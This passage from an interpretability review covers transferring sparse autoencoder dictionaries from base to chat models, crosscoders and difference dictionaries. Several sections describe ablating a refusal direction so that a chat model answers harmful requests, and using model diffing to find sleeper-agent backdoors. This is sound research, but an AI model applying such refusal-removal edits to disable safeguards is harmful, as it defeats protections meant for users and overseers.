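| Mistral-7B | Base, adjusted | 86 | 65.4% | 1,189 | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat, from scratch | 28 | 76.2% | 198 | 3.42 | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base, adjusted | 28 | 74.2% | 215 | 3.38 | 0.39 |

Before the adjustment, the base dictionaries explained 32.2% of the variance on Mistral and −160.2% on Qwen. Adjusting them on a few million tokens was enough to repair the failure on outliers.

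The adjustment also improved reconstruction of ordinary tokens. With outliers excluded, the unadjusted Mistral dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance with 126 latents per token. The adjusted one explains 65.4% with 86, and outliers are too rare to account for much of that rise. The short run therefore closed about half of the gap to the chat dictionary and cut the number of active latents by a third. On Qwen it closed nearly all of the gap, but the number of active latents rose from 18 to 28. Mistral's added loss on ordinary tokens probably didn't improve, since the unadjusted dictionary had added only 0.10.

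This was the team's first attempt on Mistral, and they suspect that better settings would improve the results. They trained and tested on the Pile, so the results don't show how well an adjusted dictionary works on conversations. They didn't adjust the Gemma v1 2B dictionary, so it is unknown whether a short training run can fix a dictionary that fails on every token.

They also didn't check whether the adjusted latents were as interpretable as those of a dictionary trained from scratch. McDougall and colleagues still cite this work as evidence that a dictionary remains interpretable when moved from a base model to a chat model.

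One technical trap affects anyone who adjusts a Gemma Scope dictionary. Its developers trained on activations divided by a constant $C$, which gave them a mean squared length of 1, and then built the constant into the released weights. If someone continues training on raw activations, the squared error is $C^2$ times larger while the L0 penalty stays the same, so the penalty has almost no effect. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives a solution, which is to estimate $C$ from the new activations and convert the biases and thresholds before training:

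$$b_{dec} \to \frac{b_{dec}}{C}, \qquad \theta \to \frac{\theta}{C}, \qquad b_{enc} \to \frac{b_{enc} + W_{enc}\,b_{dec}}{C}$$

The last conversion applies when the training code subtracts $b_{dec}$ from the activation before encoding it. Applying the same steps in reverse after training makes the dictionary usable on raw activations again. The project adjusted 20 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B this way, using 185 GPU hours in total.

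### Which text to train on

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes four dictionaries that the team behind the Mistral test later trained for Qwen1.5 0.5B. For each of the model's base and chat versions, they trained one dictionary on the Pile and one on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with many chatbots. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They put both kinds of text into Qwen's chat format, presenting each Pile document as a user's message, much as Gemma Scope's developers had done for their chat dictionaries.

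On the chat model, each dictionary did better on its own kind of text:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

The dictionary trained on unfamiliar text explains about 6 points less of the variance, even though it uses more latents. The loss is similar in both directions, so training only on conversations would make a dictionary worse at web text.

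The difference was much larger for refusals. The team calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation at the end of 64 harmless requests from its average at the end of 64 harmful ones. One latent from the LMSYS dictionary reconstructed this direction better than 32 from the Pile dictionary. The team also tried to stop the model refusing 100 harmful requests by removing a single latent's direction from it. The best LMSYS latent worked better than the best Pile latent, and slightly better than the refusal direction itself.

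The Pile latent most similar to the refusal direction was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appeared. The LMSYS latent was active mostly on the template tokens that follow a harmful request, just before the model refuses. The team's explanation is that harmful text is common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so a dictionary of this size is unlikely to learn a latent for such instructions.

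Adding chat markers to web documents evidently didn't solve this problem. A wrapped document is formatted like a conversation, but it rarely contains a request and never includes the model's answer.

The dictionary's training text mattered more than the model it was trained on for reconstructing the chat model's refusal direction. A dictionary trained on the base model with LMSYS chat text reconstructed this direction better than one trained on the chat model with Pile text. If many fine-tuned versions share one base dictionary, adding conversations to its training text would therefore help all of them at once. But the evidence comes from one small model, with one ReLU dictionary for each combination of model and text, and refusal is only one behaviour.

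For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary from the matching base dictionary and trained it further on the chat model's activations on conversations. The users' prompts came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, and the Gemma chat models wrote the replies. In their experience, starting from the base dictionary speeds up training and makes it easier to reach the intended L0. It also allows a direct comparison between the base and chat dictionaries.

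Using the model's own replies makes sense because they produce the activations a user of the dictionary will want to study. Replies written by other chatbots may contain phrases that the model would rarely choose. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* raises the same possibility but doesn't test it.

*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines how to feed conversations to the model. Dictionary developers usually join unrelated documents and cut the result into blocks of equal length. A chat model can then attend to an earlier, unrelated conversation in the same block, which changes its activations on the current one. The paper's method, FAST, applies the chat template to each conversation and runs it through the model separately.

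They compared FAST with blocks of Pile text and with blocks of the same conversations. Every dictionary was trained from scratch on about 41 million tokens, on instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families. They report errors as base-2 logarithms, which hide how much of the gain comes from the text and how much from running conversations separately. Converted to ordinary ratios, two of their results for ReLU dictionaries are:

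| Model and tokens | Error reduction from Pile blocks to conversation blocks | Further reduction from separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, special tokens | 92% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, all tokens | 14% | 2% |

In both cases the change of text accounts for most of the improvement. Separate processing helps mainly on special tokens, and it made a larger difference for JumpReLU dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut the error by about a third overall and by a factor of six on special tokens. Limiting FAST to the 2,048-token length of the blocks hardly changed these results, so longer context doesn't explain them.

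GPT-4o also rated how consistent each latent's top five passages were. On Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of the latents from FAST got a high rating, compared with 10.2% for conversation blocks and 7.0% for Pile blocks.

These comparisons used the same sparsity penalty, which doesn't guarantee the same L0. On Llama 3.1 8B, splicing in the dictionaries gave a KL divergence below 0.0001, about a thousand times smaller than the added losses in the Mistral tests. The dictionaries therefore probably used far more latents per token than usual, and the ranking might change at a normal L0. Li and colleagues also trained on very little text, so FAST's advantage may come partly from learning faster early in training.

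The safest training data for a chat model's dictionary is probably a mix of the model's own replies to varied prompts and some ordinary web text, with each conversation run through the model separately. The web text should help the dictionary keep its existing latents. For a reasoning model, the mix should include full-length reasoning traces.

### Detecting machine-written text

Better reconstruction doesn't always make a dictionary more useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* fine-tunes Gemma 2 2B to tell human writing from machine writing, then builds simpler detectors from the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries at four layers. Each detector is a sparse linear classifier that uses each latent's maximum activation in a document. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of machine-written texts that are flagged with the share of flagged texts that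 are machine-written. The last column uses only latents whose automatically written descriptions predicted their activations well.

| Dictionary | Model it reads | F1, same source as training | F1, new sources | F1, new sources, well-described latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, unchanged | Base | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.9 |
| Gemma Scope, adjusted on the task's text | Base | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
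| Gemma Scope, adjusted on the task's text | Fine-tuned detector | 97.5 | 76.1 | 75.4 |

At layer 13, the dictionary for the fine-tuned detector had an FVU of 3.4% with 24 active latents, compared with 15.5% and 68 for the adjusted dictionary on the base model. The classifier using the fine-tuned model's dictionary was also the best on familiar text, but it was far worse on new sources. On a second benchmark of unfamiliar text, F1 scores were nearly equal, but at a 5% false positive rate the classifiers on the base model detected about 86% of machine-written texts, compared with 62% for the one on the fine-tuned model.

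The dictionary reproduced the poor generalisation of the fine-tuned detector. The detector itself scored 98.0 on familiar text and 75.2 on new sources, almost the same as the classifier built from its latents. The dictionary's low FVU may also be partly a result of the fine-tuning, since a model trained only to choose between two labels may have simpler activations. The study doesn't test transfer, because it uses each dictionary on the model that dictionary was last trained on. It does show that researchers should choose the model before the dictionary. To explain the fine-tuned detector's decisions, a researcher has to study that model's activations, but a base model may supply better latents for a new detector.

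The first two rows are more relevant to adjustment, because only the dictionary changes between them. Training the dictionary further on the task's text raised F1 on new sources by 3.3 points, or by 11.3 points when the classifier could use only well-described latents. This is some evidence that adjusted latents can be interpretable, which the Mistral study didn't check. However, each dictionary had newly written descriptions, so the result doesn't show that old descriptions remain accurate after adjustment.

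### Keeping labels and tracking which latents move

Training from scratch loses the old labels, because latent 5,000 in the new dictionary is unrelated to latent 5,000 in the old one. Matching latents by direction recovers only some of the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares dictionaries that differ only in the random seed. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. TopK dictionaries varied more between seeds than ReLU ones.

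Adjusting an existing dictionary gives each latent a known starting point, so a researcher can use cosine similarity to compare its decoder direction before and after the adjustment. If the similarity is low, the latent's old label needs checking. The label may also be wrong when the similarity is high, because the encoder may have changed or the model may now use the same direction on different text.

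Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, turned this comparison into a way of studying fine-tuning itself. Their note, from Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2024, starts with a dictionary for the model before fine-tuning and trains it further on the fine-tuning text and the fine-tuned model. If both change at once, it's impossible to tell which one moved a latent, so the method changes them one at a time, in both orders:

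1. Start with the base model reading ordinary text.
2. On the first route, switch to the fine-tuning text, train the dictionary further, then switch to the fine-tuned model and train it again.
3. On the second route, switch to the fine-tuned model first and the fine-tuning text second.
4. Compare each latent's direction before and after every switch.

Both routes end with the fine-tuned model running on the fine-tuning text. A latent that changes only when the text is switched probably reflects the new subject matter. A latent is a better candidate for an effect of fine-tuning if it changes sharply when the model is switched and the text stays the same.

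The test case was a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. In a small replication that used crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model, the latents that changed most in response to both model and text were often relevant to the hidden behaviour. Training and experiments took less than an hour in total on one consumer graphics card. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat their own results as preliminary.

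Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues used much the same staged design to look for reasoning latents in the distilled Llama model. Both versions of the method need a control run of equal length on the original model and text, because latents also move when training continues. The method can also miss fine-tuning that affects only when a direction activates, because the direction itself may not move.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

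The remedies below run roughly from cheap to expensive, and they assume that the tester has already ruled out mistakes in the code.

| Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Only start-of-text, newline or template tokens fail | Keep the model's own activations there. If those tokens matter, train the old dictionary for a few million tokens with them included. |
| Reconstructions point the right way but have the wrong length | Multiply them by a constant. |
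| Reconstruction is good but a label no longer fits | Write a new label from the fine-tuned model's top passages. No training is needed. |
| Explained variance is good but added loss is high | Finish with a short run that also penalises KL divergence. |
| The error is already high when the base model reads the same text | Train the old dictionary further on that kind of text. |
| The error rises only on the fine-tuned model | Train the old dictionary further on that model's activations, including its own replies. |
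| A concept is missing or spread over many latents | Add text in which the concept is common. If that fails, train a larger dictionary. |
| The error is enormous on typical tokens, as on Gemma v1 2B | Correct for a shift in the average activation or a rotation. If neither works, train from scratch. |

The KL remedy comes from Karvonen, whose short final run reduced added loss in dictionaries that stayed on their original model. It minimises

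$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

and resets $\alpha$ for every batch so that the two terms have equal size. On a fine-tuned model, the KL term should compare the spliced predictions with that model's own. It isn't a general improvement, because its effects on SAEBench were mixed. For ReLU dictionaries, single latents became better at identifying known concepts, but removing latents became less effective at correcting a biased classifier. Someone who only needs stable labels should leave it out.

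Ideally, a tester would judge an adjusted dictionary by comparing it with one trained from scratch on the fine-tuned model, but training one for every layer would defeat the purpose of adjusting. A reasonable compromise is to train one at a single layer, measure how far the adjusted dictionary falls short of it, and only adjust the dictionaries at the other layers. Adjusting one Mistral dictionary took 5 million tokens, but a model that has changed more may need more, so the tester should track FVU and L0 on held-out text during each run and stop when both level off.

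## What successful transfer says about how much fine-tuning changes

If a base model's dictionary still works on the chat model, fine-tuning can't have changed the activations beyond what that dictionary can describe. Researchers disagree about how much change this allows. Some think the activations hardly change, others think the chat model uses its old features differently, and others think it also gains new ones.

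### Three readings of the same result

The team that tested Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 in 2024 called their results suggestive evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. They also asked why chat models refuse requests that base models don't, if the two are so similar. They planned to count how many features stay the same, change, appear or disappear.

Successful transfer is weak evidence that the two models have similar activations. Nearly identical activations guarantee transfer, but a dictionary can also transfer to activations that have moved a long way, provided they moved along directions already in the dictionary. Galichin and colleagues raise this objection, noting that more than a tenth of the tokens in their tests had clearly different activations in the two models.

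Galichin and colleagues think fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and changes when they are active. They relate this view to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that alignment training mostly teaches a model what format to answer in. One piece of evidence for that hypothesis is that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples can produce a competitive chat model. Galichin and colleagues think their refusal results show something more complex than a choice of format, and they describe drift as a fuller but not exhaustive account of fine-tuning. The guess by Gemma Scope's developers is milder because it also allows for some new features.

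The third view comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024). In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, they found latents that seemed to belong to only one of the two models, and took them to indicate features the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. They consider this compatible with the transfer results, because a base dictionary describes how the fine-tuned model uses old abstractions in new contexts, while a crosscoder describes the change through abstractions specific to one model. They suspect that the crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning takes a larger share of total training compute.

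### New components too small to affect the score

Suppose a base dictionary has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.200, and fine-tuning adds a component that carries 0.5% of the chat model's variance. If the dictionary misses this component entirely but does as well as before on everything else, its new score is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.995 \times 0.200 + 0.005 = 0.204$$

A transfer test would hardly register this, yet 0.5% is a lot of variance for one direction. Gemma 2 2B's residual vector has 2,304 entries, so the average dimension accounts for about 0.04%. A single direction can also control an important behaviour. When Galichin and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the chat model, the share of harmful requests that got a safe response fell from 100% to about 10%.

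The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much variance new components could carry, given the published scores. Galichin and colleagues found that moving a base dictionary to the chat model raised FVU by 2–3 percentage points, if they did mean percentage points. With a starting FVU of 0.2, entirely new components could account for all of that rise if they carried 2.5–3.8% of the variance, as much as 58 to 86 average dimensions carry. Small errors on old features could equally explain the rise without any new components.

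Added loss has a similar weakness because it is an average over tokens. If missing a feature raises the loss by 1 on one token in a hundred, the average rises by only 0.01, which is half the gap between the two dictionaries on Mistral's chat model.

### Describing a new concept with old latents

The dictionaries that Galichin and colleagues trained have 65,536 latents, or about 28 for every dimension of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Some combination of at most 2,304 latents can almost certainly reconstruct any vector exactly, including one for a concept the base model never had. However, only 100 latents can be active on a token. Transfer therefore tests whether a sparse combination of the old directions can reconstruct the chat model's activations, not whether each concept existed before fine-tuning.

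Requiring sparsity still makes good reconstruction hard to achieve by chance. As a rough guide, if the dictionary's directions were random, the 100 latents best aligned with a random vector would reconstruct only about a third of its squared length. Base dictionaries explain much more of real chat activations than that, so transfer is good evidence that those activations consist mostly of directions the base model already had.

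Successful transfer is weaker evidence about any one new direction, because latents that happen to point the same way can combine into a partial copy of it. In the same random setting, the 64 latents best aligned with any chosen direction would reproduce it with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The 64 latents from the refusal study reached 0.51. The match may be a coincidence, because those latents weren't chosen by alignment and real dictionaries aren't random. Still, a similarity of 0.51 is weak evidence that the base model already had the concept. The successful interventions are also inconclusive, because any vector close enough to the refusal direction should affect refusals.

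Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as new. Suppose the chat model often combines three old directions at the same token:

$$u = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + d_3}{\sqrt{3}}$$

A base dictionary reconstructs $u$ from three latents, so $u$ looks like a new use of old features. A dictionary trained on the chat model can learn $u$ as a single direction and use one active latent instead of three, which makes $u$ look like a new feature. Both dictionaries describe the same activations correctly. To decide whether $u$ is a separate feature, a researcher would have to test whether later layers respond to the combination differently than they do to its parts.

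### How a crosscoder picks out chat-only latents

A crosscoder reads the base model's activation $x$ and the chat model's activation $x'$ on the same token and computes one set of strengths for both:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}\,x + W_{enc}'\,x' + b_{enc}\right)$$

It then rebuilds each activation with that model's own directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j + b, \qquad \hat{x}' = \sum_j f_j\,d_j' + b'$$

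The original version minimises the two squared errors plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j' \rVert_2\right)$$

If latent $j$ is useless for the base model, training should shrink $d_j$ towards zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the relative norm difference, which runs from 0 to 1 like the normalised relative norm used on reasoning models. The paper calls a latent chat-only if its base direction is at most 20% as long as its chat direction, base-only if the reverse is true, and shared if the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the other.

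Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and the rest, about 99%, were shared. Almost all of the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in those cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

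Some exclusive latents were easy to interpret. Several base-only ones represented conversations with an assistant that behaves differently from Claude. But most exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, which was an early sign that something might be wrong with the method.

### Latents that only look new

Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the sparsity penalty. They describe two ways in which it can make a shared latent look chat-only.

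The first is complete shrinkage. Consider one latent in isolation, and suppose that in the base model it contributes a vector of length $a$ per unit of strength. The length that minimises the squared error plus the penalty is

$$\lVert d_j \rVert_2 = \max\left(0,\ a - \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_j]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}\right)$$

When $a$ is small enough, the penalty removes the base direction completely, even though the base model has the feature. A feature that fine-tuning only strengthened can therefore look like one that fine-tuning created.

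The second is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared feature with one shared latent, or with a base-only and a chat-only latent that are always active together. The penalty is the same in both cases:

$$f\left(\lVert d \rVert_2 + \lVert d' \rVert_2\right) = f\,\lVert d \rVert_2 + f\,\lVert d' \rVert_2$$

The loss doesn't favour a shared latent over a pair of base-only and chat-only latents, so training can produce either. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

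To detect both problems, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta\,f_j(x_i)\,d_j' - x_i \rVert_2^2$$

Dividing $\beta_j$ by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a latent that only the chat model uses and near 1 for one that both models use equally. The ratio is then calculated separately for two parts of the base activation. A high ratio in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstruction indicates decoupling, since other latents then represent the same information.

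Minder and colleagues applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, using 50 million tokens of web and chat text. The original type of crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents. They counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio was below 0.2 for the reconstruction error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 latents did not meet both thresholds.

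Their remedy is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it ranks latents by their strength times the summed lengths of their two directions, and keeps the top $nk$. This doesn't push a small base direction toward zero, and splitting a feature in two uses two of the $nk$ places. With both crosscoders at an L0 of about 100, the BatchTopK one found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the test.

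Chat-specific latents remained after the correction. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder. The BatchTopK group contained more chat-specific ones at every threshold they tried. They saw similar effects on Llama 3 chat models and on models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The limit of 0.5 is fairly loose, because a latent can meet it while contributing almost half as much to the base model's reconstruction as to the chat model's. However, the BatchTopK latents' ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents.

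### What the remaining latents do

Many of the surviving latents represent concepts that are useful in a chat model but rarely in a base model. Several relate to refusal, each with its own trigger. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another activates with a strength of 48 on a message expressing dislike of French people but does not activate on a question about building a bomb. Other latents respond when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information, or asks for a summary or a rewrite. One responds to questions about personal experience, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" but only 16 when the question is about people in general.

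About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on template tokens, so a transfer test that skips those tokens would miss much of what these latents represent.

Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents account for. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions on 512 conversations. The table shows how much each addition reduced the divergence compared with the plain base activation:

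| Added to the base activation | Whole reply | First nine tokens measured |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, either crosscoder | 59% | 78% |
| BatchTopK, upper half by norm difference | – | 50% |
| BatchTopK, lower half by norm difference | – | 6% |

The contrast between the upper and lower halves of the 3,176 highest-scoring latents is good evidence that the latents labelled most chat-specific matter for behaviour. In the original type of crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, so the label was mostly an artefact there.

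Over whole replies, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part they reconstructed. A list of chat-only latents therefore doesn't fully describe what fine-tuning changed.

### Why a chat-specific latent may still be an old feature

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted. The ambiguity arises because the crosscoder gives each latent a single strength for both models. Suppose the base model has a direction for danger that is active on news reports, and fine-tuning makes the chat model use it on harmful requests too. On those requests the chat activation contains the direction and the base activation doesn't, so the crosscoder can represent the difference only with a latent that has no base direction.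 Latent Scaling would confirm that this latent is chat-specific, because only the chat model uses the direction on those tokens, even though the base model already had it.

Comparing the latent's chat direction with those of a base dictionary for the same layer can help show whether fine-tuning reused an existing feature. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09, so a match of 0.7 or more would be strong evidence of reuse. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the feature is new, since the base model may have a feature that its dictionary missed.

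The number of exclusive latents can also mislead. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues consistently found nearly as many latents exclusive to the base model as to the fine-tuned model, often active on similar text. If fine-tuning mainly added features, the fine-tuned model would be expected to have more. They reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by drawing all the features from a common pool and varying how often each was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once appeared as exclusive latents on both sides, even though both models had them. This fits drift well, but they present it only as a plausible partial explanation. The symmetry also isn't universal. A public crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents has about 225 specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model.

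An opposite bias hides real differences. A shared latent reduces the error on two models, while an exclusive latent reduces it on only one, so a crosscoder with too few latents favours shared ones. An exclusive latent is then learned only if it is active often, and it may combine several unrelated concepts. In the comparison by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. When they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and reduced the sparsity penalty on those, most of the exclusive latents came to represent a single concept. With this change, about 90% of the exclusive latents in a comparison involving a model with a hidden trigger related to the behaviour its developers had planted.

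Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve a fixed set of latents for each model. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false positives. It suits finding differences, but it can't measure how many there are, because the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents in advance.

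The original penalty therefore produces too many exclusive latents, and competition for places suppresses real ones. The problem may be worse for small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. Neither 5,000 latents in a million nor 225 in 16,384 is a usable estimate of how many features fine-tuning adds.

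### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A more direct approach is to ignore what the models share and train a dictionary on the difference between their activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the equations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(x' - x) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \widehat{x' - x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Whatever is identical in the two models cancels out, so shared features no longer compete with the changes for places in the dictionary.

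Some of the team behind the BatchTopK crosscoder trained such a dictionary on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and repeated the KL test. Adding its reconstruction of the difference to the base activation closed 88% of the gap in behaviour, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The dictionary explained 82% of the variance. A version with 2,304 latents, one per dimension, explained 76% of the variance and still closed 82% of the gap. The team took this as a hint that part of the difference between the models' activations is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. If they are right, a rise in FVU after transfer can also overstate how much fine-tuning has changed.

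In a separate two-week project, researchers trained a difference dictionary with about 18,000 latents on the same models and looked for latents that explain specific changes in wording. One latent mostly suppressed the phrase "or concerns". When they ran the base model up to layer 13 and the chat model from there on, this hybrid continued one greeting with the phrase in 42% of attempts. Adding the latent's direction lowered this to 2%. The project is preliminary, but it suggests that fine-tuning can also work by suppressing text the base model would have produced, which a search for added features could miss.

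Difference dictionaries don't settle whether a feature is new either. An old feature that becomes active in a new place adds its direction to $x' - x$ just as a new feature would, and an old feature that stops being active subtracts its direction. The advantage of difference dictionaries is that they isolate the directions of change, so a researcher can then test how well a few latents from a base dictionary reconstruct each one.

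### Controls that could separate the readings

Three controls would help, preferably on the same pair of models.

The first test reuses the baseline suggested for the intersection ratio, which adds random vectors of the same length as the change fine-tuning made. This time, the tester calculates how much of each added vector the base dictionary reproduces. The tester should also add a second kind of vector, made by subtracting the average base activation from other base activations and scaling the results to the same length, because these contain only old features. If fine-tuning mainly reuses old features, the dictionary should reproduce the fine-tuning change about as well as it reproduces this second kind, and much better than the random vectors. If fine-tuning adds new features, the result should fall between the two, and the errors should repeatedly lie along the same few directions.

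The second control uses dictionaries trained from several random seeds. Two dictionaries for the same model can share as few as 30% of their latents, so a latent that appears only in the chat dictionary is weak evidence of a new feature. A better candidate is a latent that recurs across several chat dictionaries and has no match in any of several base dictionaries, all trained on the same text. Crosscoders need a similar baseline. A researcher could train one on the base model and a copy of it that has had slightly more ordinary pretraining. The number of exclusive latents would show roughly how many to expect when the two models differ little.

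The third control limits the test to tokens on which the two models behave differently. Minder and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the models' predictions was more than three times as high on the first nine tokens measured as over whole replies, so an average over long texts understates the difference. On tokens where the models differ, the tester can add only the change that the base dictionary can represent, $\hat{x}' - \hat{x}$, to the base activation, run the chat model's remaining layers, and measure how much of the gap in behaviour this closes. The tester can then repeat this with a chat dictionary and a difference dictionary for comparison.

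| Control | Activations nearly the same | Old features, new uses | New features as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of equal size | The fine-tuning shift is small on nearly all tokens | The base dictionary reproduces it about as well as a shift made of old features | Part of it is missing, along a few recurring directions |
| Several seeds | Chat and base dictionaries match as well as two base dictionaries do | The same, but latents are active on different tokens | Some latents recur only in chat dictionaries |
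| Tokens where behaviour differs | Even here the activations differ little | The base dictionary closes nearly as much of the gap as the others | The base dictionary closes clearly less |

A latent that looks new on all three controls could still correspond to something the base model represents only on text missing from the test. Searching a much larger and more varied body of text for base activations that contain the direction would make this less likely. If steering the base model with the direction changed its output coherently, that would suggest its later layers could already use the direction before fine-tuning.
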